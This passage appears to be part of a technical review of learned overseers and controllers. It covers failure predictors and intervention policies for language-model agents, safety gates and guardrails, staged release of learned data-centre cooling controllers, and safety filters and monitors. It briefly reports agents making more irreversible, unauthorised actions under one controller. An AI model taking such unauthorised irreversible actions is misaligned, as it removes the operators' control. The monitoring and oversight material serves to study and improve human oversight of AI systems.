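where p is the agent's failure rate on its own, r is the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of successful runs that they disrupt. Their failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a failing example above a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the overseer either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, this cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. For another, GLM-4.7, the best variant made no difference.

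Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the failure rate, r and d in a pilot of 50 tasks. In ALFWorld, one agent failed 89% of the time, with r at 12% and d at 56%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the clearest gain was 2.8 points.

Failure predictors may also learn little about the run itself. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied agents that fix software issues. A score based only on how many other models had failed to fix an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that used the run reached about 0.62, and did not measurably improve prediction once the issue's difficulty and the model were known. These predictors were fairly simple text models, so better ones might find more useful information in the run.

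The right response to a failure depends on its cause. An overseer should stop the run or ask a person if the issue is too hard, switch models if the agent is too weak, and retry if only this attempt went wrong. In a pilot with repeated runs, variation between attempts by the same model on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Retrying can therefore help, but the predictors could not identify which runs it would help.

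A failure score can still save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. According to Shi and Assunção, restarting raised the system's success rate by only 0.2 points. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a method that learns readable rules for intervening, with proven limits on false alarms and missed failures. Those limits make an alarm more trustworthy, but they don't show that intervening will work.

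### Training on the results of each action

To find out what an intervention achieves, Zhang and colleagues used branching:

1. They ran an agent built on a small open model and recorded the run.
2. They replayed the record to a chosen step, and kept the replay only if it matched the original throughout.
3. From that step, they let the agent continue in one copy and handed over to ALFWorld's built-in planner in another. Stopping always scored 0.
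4. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict the results from 26 features of the run so far.
5. They chose the decision thresholds on one set of tasks and tested the overseer on another.

The overseer never runs trial branches in service. It reads the features and chooses an action in 1.4 milliseconds.

The central experiment changed only the label that the forest learned to predict, keeping the features, the learning method and the form of the decision rule fixed. Regret is the average difference in utility between the chosen action and the best branch. The main test covered 26 combinations of model and random seed. Another test covered eight combinations and spread the decision points over the whole run.

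| Training label | Regret, main test | Regret, points throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Utility of handing over, minus utility of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Success after handing over | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities, with a rule that compares them | 0.069 | 0.095 |

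Changing the label from failure to the utility of handing over removed more than 80% of the regret in the main test. Using the difference between the utilities of handing over and continuing did worse because it can't show when to stop. For example, the difference is 0.5 when handing over is worth −0.2 and continuing −0.7, and the overseer should stop. It is also 0.5 when they are worth 0.9 and 0.4, but then the overseer should hand over.

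The utility of handing over is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded alone. It worked well here because the agent was usually failing too in states that the planner could not rescue. When Zhang and colleagues made the planner stop after two or three steps, the labels based on handing over did worse on average than the failure label, and only the pair of utilities still did better. Predicting both utilities is therefore the safer default.

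The benefit also depends on having an intervention that works. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks, the overseer reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to make the same model answer again, regret fell by only 0.02 to 0.03.

Collecting both branches took about twice as long as letting the agent continue. In a separate test with four actions, running a quarter of the additional branches gave 92% of the gain when the algorithm chose the ones it was most uncertain about. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) applies a similar method to teams of agents. Each trial leaves out one component, such as a verifier, and a controller learns when the team can do without it.

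### The closed-loop test

Zhang and colleagues then froze their overseers and ran them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. They had trained these versions on handovers to GPT-5.4 instead of the planner, and GPT-5.4 also took over in the test. The overseer could act after every step.

| Policy | Succeeded | Failed | Stopped | Handed over | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
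| Always hand over | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Overseer trained on failure | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.146 |
| Overseer trained on the results of each action | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.020 |
| Stop at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The overseer trained on the results of each action handed over less often than the failure-trained overseer, and more of its runs succeeded. Its utility was also higher in all six combinations of model and seed. This is good evidence that the advantage holds when the overseer's own decisions shape the run.

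The last row limits the practical claim. The scoring penalizes a failure as much as it rewards a success, so giving up at once scores only 0.03 below the best overseer. The benefit would be larger for an operator who penalizes failures less. The experiment also doesn't measure the gains from better handovers and better stopping separately.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, found that decisions that are good individually can still produce a bad run. Their controller works in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tool-use tasks, and decides whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They trained it on 3,115 branches from 1,036 decision points. When it acted throughout a run, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the average task score fell by 0.071. They then added a rule that permanently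 returned control to the agent once the controller chose the same action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23%, and the average score rose to 0.034 above the agent's score without the controller.

The training labels help explain this. Each branch measures one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, but a controller that keeps intervening never lets that behaviour resume. The rule also raised average scores on new kinds of tasks, though the gain could have been chance for two of the three agents tested. Critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without authorisation, became more common in every evaluation that reported them, so the higher scores don't mean that the agent became safer.

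The labels were unstable. Across three rounds of branching from the same 725 points, the best action changed at 345 of them. When Zhang and colleagues repeated each ALFWorld branch five times, the best action changed at only 4% of points. A developer can measure how often it changes on a small sample before deciding how many times to run each branch.

### Learning from whole runs

Branching requires a task that can restart from the middle. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) uses complete runs instead. Its controller sits in the harness, the program that surrounds a language model and decides which step comes next. The controller observes the progress, tool outputs, errors and remaining budget, and chooses one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model then carries out the operation and is not retrained.

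The only reward is the score G at the end. Tasks differ in difficulty, so Yi and Song compare each run with the average of all runs on the same task, and use the result in advantage weighting:

A = G − average G for the task
w = exp(A / β)
loss = −average of [ w × Σ log π(a|s) ]

The sum covers every step of the run. Suppose two runs on an easy task score 0.9 and 0.8, and two on a hard task score 0.4 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the run that scored 0.4 gets a weight of 4.5 and the run that scored 0.9 gets 1.6, because 0.4 is further above its task's average. Every step in a run gets that run's weight, so a useless step in a good run also becomes more likely.

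Yi and Song tested six domains of their own, each with 80 training tasks and 20 held-out ones, and adaptations of two public benchmarks with 16 training and 20 held-out tasks each. These are the changes in average score, in percentage points, compared with the original harness:

| Setting | Learned controller | Plain imitation | Check before every submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (public) | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 |
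| Database questions (public) | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Research | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Long memory | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| Use of several tools | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 |

The large gains over imitation are real, but they appear in only three of eight settings, and the two largest come from the settings with the fewest training tasks. The same scoring procedure produced both the training reward and the test results, so the controller may partly have learned to do what that procedure scores highly.

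The clearest change in behaviour was that the controller checked more often before submitting. In retail, the share of runs with a check rose from 0% to 17.2%. Even if checking had raised the score in all of those runs from 0 to a perfect 1, the average would have risen by only 17.2 points, so checking can't explain the whole gain of 18.2 points. In research, the controller also submitted too early in 25% more of the runs, which may have cancelled the benefit of checking.

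Yi and Song acknowledge that their controller, as is usual with advantage weighting, can only strengthen patterns already in its data, such as revising an answer after a failed check. A developer with a gym can add runs that show a missing pattern.

### Guardrails that also recover

Stopping an agent is safe only if the system it controls stays safe without further commands. A car heading for an obstacle, for example, needs a steering command. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a safety filter for language-model agents by learning a monitor and a fallback together.

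They define a margin ℓ that is negative after a failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cost of a shopping cart. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the fallback does its best:

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ

The value of an action, Q, is the smaller of the next margin and the expected value of the next state. If Q is negative, the filter replaces the action with the one that has the highest Q. The filter can therefore detect mistakes that do no immediate harm. Suppose a shopper can remove five more items before checkout and has to remove the five most expensive to get within budget. Removing a cheaper item lowers the total but makes the budget impossible to meet.

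In a simulated driving task that gave the model only text descriptions, the fallback reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that knew the exact positions and 40% for the best general-purpose model without this training. A monitor that looked only one step ahead did not substantially raise the success rate of the agents it protected, even with a good fallback, because it raised the alarm when recovery was already impossible.

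The learned monitor was still too optimistic, detecting only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. In the shopping task, it met the budget for seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, but eight carts are too few to show whether either performs better. Pandya and colleagues' method also requires a simulator that reliably reports safety failures, which many agent tasks lack.

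### A gate around a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for both products, and an ordinary controller adjusts the flows. A gate copies the column's current state, simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposal and checks nine limits. If the simulation breaks any of them, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted.

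The language model follows a prompt, the gate follows fixed rules, and neither was trained in the gym. The design is a useful comparison because the gate simulates a proposal's consequences during live operation, whereas a learned overseer has to predict them.

When the column started far from its targets, the language model without the gate had about a third of the error of a standard controller that plans with a linear model. But its error was about ten times the standard controller's when the feed changed while the column was already on target, so Rosenthal recommends the standard controller for that job.

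At one operating point, the language model replaced the original targets with the column's drifting state in six of ten runs. The gate let the first steps pass because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. Later it stopped the drift and cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77. By then, the last accepted target had already drifted, and the gate rejected the model's attempt to return to the original. Adding one line to the prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs of a repeat test.

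The limits caused more trouble than the language model did. The target purity of the top product was 99%, which was also its upper limit, so any overshoot broke the limit. Such overshoots accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. At another operating point, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so none of the runs could start.

The gate also had the advantage of a simulation that copied the column exactly, except that it assumed a constant feed. A simulation of a real column would differ from it in other ways too, a problem known as the reality gap.

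### Learning in service

Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, let a harness controller learn while the agent worked. For each task, the controller chose one of 729 combinations of prompt style, tool use, memory, planning, checking and step limit. One version, a bandit, estimated the reward of each combination and usually chose the best. The other, REINFORCE, made combinations more likely after good results. Paul compared them with random choice and with a fixed prompt whose examples an optimiser had selected in advance. With Haiku, a small Claude model, and 60 tasks per run, the success rates were:

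| Task | Random choice | Fixed prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 64% | 96% | 60% | 62% |
| Coding | 94% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Questions with retrieval | 22% | 39% | 24% | 23% |

On tool use, the learning controllers did no better than random choice. Sixty tasks can cover at most 8% of the combinations, so Paul extended the test to 300 tasks per run, but the controllers' success rates still reached only 61% to 65%. He attributes this to too few episodes, which is plausible. However, the bandit's success rate rose only from 62% in the first 50 tasks to 68% in the last 50, so the test doesn't show that more episodes would close the gap.

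An early version failed its first five tool-use tasks while learning, and in live service these would have been real requests. The bandit had started with equal estimates and broken ties in favour of the first combination on its list, which gave the agent no tools.

A gym can cheaply generate the episodes that are scarce in live deployment. Paul's whole study, with 4,620 episodes, cost $7.62. He recommends starting with the optimised fixed prompt, then letting the controller learn online and passing uncertain cases to a person. The results support starting with that prompt, but he did not test whether online learning would then improve on it.

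### What simulated users and tools leave out

None of these controllers worked with real users or live business systems. Paul's tool-use tasks ran on a mock customer database. ALFWorld replays matched the original runs exactly, but a live website may have changed by the time a developer replays a run. Real tools also time out, complete half an operation or lock a record that somebody else is using. A controller that has never encountered these faults can't have learned whether to wait, retry or hand over.

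In one test by Pandya and colleagues, the guardrail advised a driver simulated by another language model. When the driver followed only urgent advice, the guardrail learned to stress the danger and write the safe action in capitals. The share of drives that reached the goal safely rose from 26% to 42%. But a real driver might find the warnings irritating and ignore them, especially since the guardrail intervened at 72% of steps.

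A language model may also be a poor substitute for a human supervisor. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared people and language models that watched a student reason through brain teasers. The models intervened in 94% of cases, typically about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened in 74%, typically about three quarters of the way through. An agent trained with a simulated supervisor may therefore come to rely on earlier and more frequent help than a person would give.

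The penalty for a handover is another assumption. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.05, which is reasonable for a call to another model. If the handover goes to a person who needs an hour to understand the case, the right penalty might be 0.5. In the earlier example, handing over would then beat stopping only if the person had more than an 80% chance of success, instead of 57.5%. An overseer trained with the lower penalty would hand over every case between those two thresholds, although stopping would be better. The operator should measure how long real handovers take and how often they succeed before training the overseer.

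## Moving from the gym to live operation

A controller that passes its acceptance tests in the gym will still encounter readings, delays and faults that the gym did not simulate. Engineers therefore give it control of the plant in stages and keep the old controller ready to take over.

### Four stages of release

| Stage | What the new controller may do | Evidence that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Receive live readings and log commands that nobody carries out | It passed the closed-loop tests in the gym |
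| Advice | Recommend commands to an operator | Live readings resemble those in the gym, and the logged commands look sensible |
| Narrow authority | Control part of the plant, or depart slightly from the old controller | Operators rarely reject its advice, and the fallback has worked in a drill |
| Full authority | Control the whole plant, with a filter and a fallback | It broke no limits, and the plant responded as the gym predicted |

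Parallel running is good at finding connection errors. If the live thermometer reports Fahrenheit, 25 °C arrives as 77 and the server hall's feedback rule outputs a command for full power, which anyone reading the log will notice. But parallel running is an open-loop test however long it lasts, because the old controller determines the temperature.

In the advice stage, the controller recommends actions and a person carries them out. Google started this way in 2016, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Its data-centre operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort.

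The advisory stage also makes a controller look safer than it is, because operators reject some of its bad recommendations. Suppose one recommendation in 2,000 would overheat the hall, and operators catch nine out of ten of these. At 288 recommendations a day, the hall overheats about once every 69 days, but it would overheat about once a week without the operators. The evidence for the next stage should therefore include the rejected recommendations. The advisory stage is impossible for fast plants, since nobody can approve 60 commands a second.

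Restricting a new controller's authority limits the damage it can do, provided that engineers calculate the restriction for the worst plausible plant. Suppose the controller may depart from the feedback rule by at most 1 unit, and always commands 1 unit too little. With a clean filter, the hall settles at 26 °C. With the cooling efficiency k at 0.8, it settles at 27.5 °C, above the 27 °C limit. Reducing the permitted departure to 0.4 units lowers this to 26.9 °C.

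Another option is to hand over only some of the equipment at first. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe tests in a commercial data centre in China. The operator began by letting the researchers' controller run four of the 11 air-cooling units in a server room, then six, and finally all of them.

Live operation can't prove that failures are rare. Zhan and colleagues report about 2,000 hours, or 83 days, without a safety violation. By the rule of three, this excludes only rates above about one violation every four weeks, even if the days were independent. The case for giving the controller full authority therefore also depends on the gym tests and on the safeguards that stop bad commands from reaching the plant.

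### When the old controller takes over

Engineers should write down the conditions for a return to the old controller before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the new one running. For the hall, the list could be:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The plant is close to a limit | Two readings in a row above 26.5 °C |
| The safety filter keeps intervening | It changes more than 5% of a day's commands |
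| Readings are missing or contradictory | Two thermometers differ by more than 1 °C |
| The plant behaves unlike the gym | In an hour, the hall warms 1 °C more than predicted |
| The connection fails | No new command for ten minutes |
| Someone has changed the plant | A technician replaces the chiller |
| An operator asks for it | At any time, without giving a reason |

Switching between controllers can itself cause trouble. Suppose the old controller removes permanent errors by adding 0.1 times the sum of all past errors to its command. If the new controller has held the hall at 26 °C for a day, that sum has reached 288, so the old controller adds 28.8 units of cooling to its command when it takes over. It then runs the chiller at full power long after the hall has become too cold. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the idle controller's sum so that its command matches the active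 controller's.

The switch back to the old controller should be automatic. After a fault, the new controller should regain control only after someone has found the cause, because otherwise the two may alternate for hours.

### Safety filters

A safety filter acts faster than a rollback, because it checks every command.

#### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can analyse fully, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the plant until the plant's state nears the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The switch then hands control to the simple controller.

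For the hall, the trusted controller could command full cooling until the temperature is back at 25 °C. If k is at least 0.5 and the heat load is at most 6, the hall never gets warmer under full cooling. The switch to the trusted controller must also allow for the worst command the learned controller could give before the next check. One "off" command adds 1.2 °C, so the switch should happen at 25.8 °C. This argument does not require understanding how the learned controller works.

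The argument depends on the thermometer's timing. If readings arrive five minutes late, two "off" commands can take effect before the switch reacts, and the boundary drops to 24.6 °C. This is below the target, so the learned controller would hardly ever be in control. A switch that stores the last command can calculate the current temperature and use a higher boundary, but it then relies on the plant model.

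#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects commands gradually instead of switching between controllers. It is a function B of the state that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the hall, B = 27 − T. In continuous time, a common form of the condition is

dB/dt ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. The plant may approach the limit, but more and more slowly as the remaining margin shrinks. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also give the version for a controller that acts in steps:

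B(next) ≥ ρ B(now), with ρ between 0 and 1

After n steps, the margin is at least ρⁿ times what it was at the start, so it never becomes negative. Substituting the hall's equation, with a heat load of 6, gives

27 − T − 0.2 (6 − k u) ≥ ρ (27 − T)

and solving for the command gives

u ≥ [ 6 − 5 (1 − ρ)(27 − T) ] / k

With k at 1, the lowest permitted commands are:

| Temperature | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
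|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 °C | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 26.0 °C | 1.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 26.5 °C | 3.5 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 27.0 °C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The filter changes the proposed command as little as possible. At 26 °C with ρ at 0.8, it raises a command from 3 to 5 but leaves a command of 7 unchanged. With ρ at 0, the filter only requires the next temperature to stay at or below 27 °C, while a higher ρ makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

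With several actuators, the condition often takes the form a·v ≥ b, where v is the list of proposed commands. If v breaks it, the smallest sufficient correction is

v(safe) = v + (b − a·v) a / |a|²

Suppose a robot is half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. If α is 1 per second, the filter halves the robot's speed towards the wall and leaves its sideways speed unchanged.

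#### When the plant model is wrong

Both kinds of filter rely on a model to determine which commands are safe. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that barrier methods often assume this model is accurate.

Suppose the barrier filter uses a k of 1, the real value is 0.8, and the learned controller always proposes "off", so the filter sets every command. Holding the temperature steady takes a command of 7.5, and the filter doesn't issue one that high until the hall is above its limit. The hall settles at 27.3 °C with ρ at 0 and at 28.5 °C with ρ at 0.8. The setting that intervenes earliest therefore allows the largest breach, because its required command rises more slowly with temperature and the hall has to get hotter before the filter commands enough cooling.

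Using the lowest plausible k in the formula fixes this. With an assumed k of 0.7 and ρ at 0.8, the hall settles at 26.25 °C when the real k is 0.8, and at exactly 27 °C when it is 0.7. However, this restricts the controller more than necessary when the filter is clean. If the controller always takes the lowest permitted command, the hall then settles at 25.2 °C, although anything up to 27 °C would be safe.

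Simplex fails when the trusted controller can no longer recover. If k falls to 0.4, full cooling removes only 4.8 of the 6 units of heat. Simplex switches controllers at 25.8 °C as designed, but the hall still passes 27 °C half an hour later. No cooling command would help, so the fallback also needs another action, such as moving computing work to a different hall.

Both filters also fail if the thermometer sticks at 25 °C. Simplex never switches, and the barrier filter with ρ = 0.8 allows a command of 4, which overheats the hall within half an hour. A second thermometer would protect against this better than a more elaborate filter.

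### Training with a filter, then removing it

A filter that corrects every bad command during training can leave the controller dependent on it. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the filter with an additional reward term. The term penalises commands that break the barrier condition, and also commands that differ from what the filter would have chosen. They tested the combination on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts:

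| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The controller that trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than a controller that had never had one. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement, since training with the reward alone did almost as well as training with both. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rate without a runtime filter was then 91.7% after training with both and 87.6% after training with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training.

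Removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues did without it because humanoid robots have little spare computing power and their noisy position estimates make a runtime filter unreliable. Their method worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles even when told to walk into them and climbed 30 cm steps that a controller trained without the method could not. They give no success rates for the hardware. In a server hall, checking a command every five minutes takes almost no computing power, so the sensible choice is to train with the filter and keep it in live operation.

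Durkin and colleagues correct the actions of a controller that has already finished training. Their plant is a simulated chemical reactor that makes a polymer and can overheat uncontrollably. They trained controllers on records from ordinary feedback controllers with randomly chosen settings, using behaviour cloning and implicit Q-learning (IQL). They also trained a network to predict the cost c(s, a) of each action, where the cost is the distance from the target temperature and polymer concentration. In service, the correction moves each proposed action a short way towards lower predicted cost:

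a ← a − η × (slope of c with respect to a)

where η sets the size of the step. The network's structure makes the cost bowl-shaped in the action, so following the slope can't end in a false minimum.

The correction raised cloning's average score from 39.5 to 71.3, but IQL's only from 92.0 to 92.3, on a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 100. IQL benefited in its bad runs. In reactor startup, its average score fell from 98.6 to 96.7, while its worst score rose from 72.7 to 81.1.

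An ordinary network predicted costs more accurately than the bowl-shaped one, explaining 99% of their variation instead of 73%, but its corrections were worse. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature often went in opposite directions. Engineers should therefore test a correction model in closed loop, just as they test the controller.

Durkin and colleagues call their method a safety layer, but its cost measures distance from the targets, and its correction doesn't enforce a limit. The cost network also learned from the same records as the controller, so a gap in the data can cause errors in both. A reactor that can overheat would still need a separate filter to limit its temperature.

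### Data-centre cooling in service

Data centres are the best-documented case of learned controllers running large plants. Experimenting on a data centre is risky, and Meta (2022) gave this as its reason for building a simulator. It warned that a single miscalculation could cause problems such as a loss of power.

In August 2018, Google announced that it had moved from advice to direct control. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the energy use and temperature that different actions would produce, and picks the best action that meets its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

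- The program discards actions whose effects it is unsure about.
- It checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it again.
- The cloud program and the data centre stay in constant contact.
- A monitor watches for violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, the system automatically moves to a neutral state.
- Transfers of control are gradual.
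- The conventional rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can take over at any time.

The second check runs on site, so a mistake in the cloud program can't disable it. Google also kept the program within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. That figure compares the system with past performance, not with a conventional controller running over the same period, so other changes may have contributed.

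Google's system is an example of staged authority and layered checks, but not of a controller trained in a gym, because it improved with live data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description also fits predictive control, in which a program plans with a model. The survey does count a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

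The controller in that project, by contrast, learned on live buildings. The team had no accurate simulator and retrained it every day. In a fairer comparison than Google's, the controller ran the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building on alternate days with Trane's own controller, for three months each. It used 9% and 13% less energy, respectively, after adjustment for weather and demand.

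Each command had to satisfy 59 rules about commands and 24 about future readings. The controller could guarantee that it met the first kind but not the second, which depended on its predictions being right. It sometimes broke the limits on readings, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some limits were so tight that neither controller could meet them.

Meta's controller is the closest match to training in a gym. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a training program that starts from recorded conditions, tries actions in a physics simulator and trains the controller on those that score best. Since 2021, the controller has set the airflow in one pilot region, while conventional controls still manage temperature and humidity. On average, it cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures never left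 the permitted range. In 2024, Meta was extending it to other existing data centres.

Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on past logs because they considered an accurate simulator too hard to build. They measured success as the energy used by the air-cooling units, divided by the energy used by the servers. Compared with conventional control, the ratio fell by:

| Units under learned control | Server room A | Server room B |
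|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% to 18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

The conventional results in this table come from two days in May, while the tests with all units were in October and November, so the season may have affected the comparison. The ratio also leaves out the plant that chills the water. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further, which moves some of the work to that plant, so the total saving may be smaller. Zhan and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare their controller with alternatives, because the commercial data centre restricted what they could try. Two other learning methods saved energy in the test room but broke the temperature limit.

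None of these accounts reports damaged equipment or an outage. They all come from the systems' developers or operators, so they are better evidence that safe operation is possible than of how often something goes wrong.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A controller can't be relied on to detect when a situation is new to it, so a separate monitor has to do this. The simplest monitor checks whether each reading lies within the range seen in training, but it misses unusual combinations of readings. For example, a temperature of 25 °C and a command of 10 are both ordinary for the hall, but if they persist together, either the filter is clogged or the heat load has grown.

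Comparing the plant with the gym's predictions catches such cases. Suppose k drops to 0.9, so at a command of 6 the hall warms 0.12 °C more per step than the gym predicts. If each thermometer reading has a random error of 0.1 °C, the difference between two readings has an error of 0.14 °C, which hides the extra warming in a single step. But over an hour the extra warming adds up to about 1.4 °C, while the error stays at 0.14 °C because only the first and last readings affect the total.

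The monitor's threshold also determines the number of false alarms. If the monitor reacts to any single step more than three standard deviations from the prediction, it will raise about three false alarms every four days in a healthy hall, and operators will soon ignore it. If it uses the hourly total instead, the threshold can be much higher and the monitor will still catch the clogged filter.

Unfamiliar conditions can result from good performance. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, trained a controller for a simulated running robot on data from random movements. A network trained to recognise that data clearly distinguished the controller's own runs from it, because the controller had learned to run. A monitor for a released controller should therefore compare live operation with that controller's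 test runs in the gym, not with its training data.

Maintenance can look like a fault too. Luo and colleagues describe temperature sensors that drifted for months and then jumped when recalibrated, and cooling equipment that became more efficient as soon as it was cleaned. A maintenance log lets engineers tell these events from real faults.

### Why live fine-tuning can first do harm

Adapting the released controller by letting it keep learning from live data can make it perform worse. Lee and colleagues trained a controller for the simulated running robot offline with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then continued training it with a standard online algorithm that used only new data. The average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

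The cause is the extrapolation error that also affects offline training. Suppose the controller's usual action earns 1 point per step indefinitely, so with γ at 0.9 it is worth 10. During live learning, the controller tries another action, which earns 0.5 points and leads to a state that was missing from the training data. The true value of that state is 5, but the network guesses 15. The update gives the new action a value of

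0.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 14

when its true value is 5. The controller now abandons the better action, and its performance suffers until it has visited the new state often enough to correct the guess. On a live plant, each of those visits is real.

Sampling evenly from the combined old and new data avoided the initial drop, but the controller then improved slowly because most of the data was old. Lee and colleagues trained a network to estimate how closely each recorded step resembles the controller's current behaviour, and used similar steps more often. They also averaged the value estimates of five controllers trained separately with CQL, which made overestimating the value of an unfamiliar action less likely. On most of the simulated running and walking tasks, the combined method learned faster and ended with better results than the alternatives.

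On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method needed 40,000 to 80,000 additional steps. At one step every five minutes, that would take 140 to 280 days in the hall.

Estimates that are too low can also cause a drop in performance. If CQL has pushed the estimate for a good action down from 10 to 3, a mediocre new action with a correctly measured value of 5 looks better. Cal-QL, a method from 2023, prevents this by keeping estimates at or above the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data.

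In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) still called the early drop a major challenge. They trained controllers for simulated legged robots on clean data, then continued the training while deliberately disturbing the commands to the joints, as a faulty motor would. These controllers withstood disturbances better than those trained only offline, and training was faster than starting from scratch. Steadily increasing the share of disturbed episodes made the robots worse at normal walking, but adjusting that share to the controller's current performance reduced this side effect.

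Researchers call this stage "online", but in both papers it took place in a simulator. A simulator is also the right place for it in practice, because a reset undoes the early drop and the live controller can stay frozen in the meantime.

### Updating by version

Live data still improves the controller, but through the gym:

1. The plant's log records every reading, the proposed and executed commands, and the controller's version.
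2. Engineers compare the log with the gym's predictions, then correct the gym's parameters and add any new faults.
3. They run the current controller in the corrected gym to check that it behaves as it did on the plant.
4. They train a new version there and repeat the acceptance tests with fresh scenarios.
5. The new version goes through the release stages, and the previous one remains available for a rollback.

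The first step distinguishes between proposed and executed commands because the safety filter can change what the controller proposes. Suppose the controller proposes 3 at 26 °C, the filter raises this to 5, and the hall warms by 0.2 °C. The executed command gives the correct k of 1. An engineer who uses the proposed command will calculate a k of 1.67, and the next controller will train in a gym where cooling is much too powerful.

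Logs from a steady controller can also hide the effects of its commands. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often didn't depend on the commands at all, because the old controller had hardly varied them. The model's overall accuracy still looked good. They found the fault with tests based on engineering knowledge, such as checking how the predicted energy use changed when they moved the chilled-water setting by half a degree Fahrenheit. A gym built on a learned model needs the same tests before anyone trains a controller in it.

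How often to repeat the cycle depends on how fast the plant changes. For data-centre cooling, Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data and retraining every few months.

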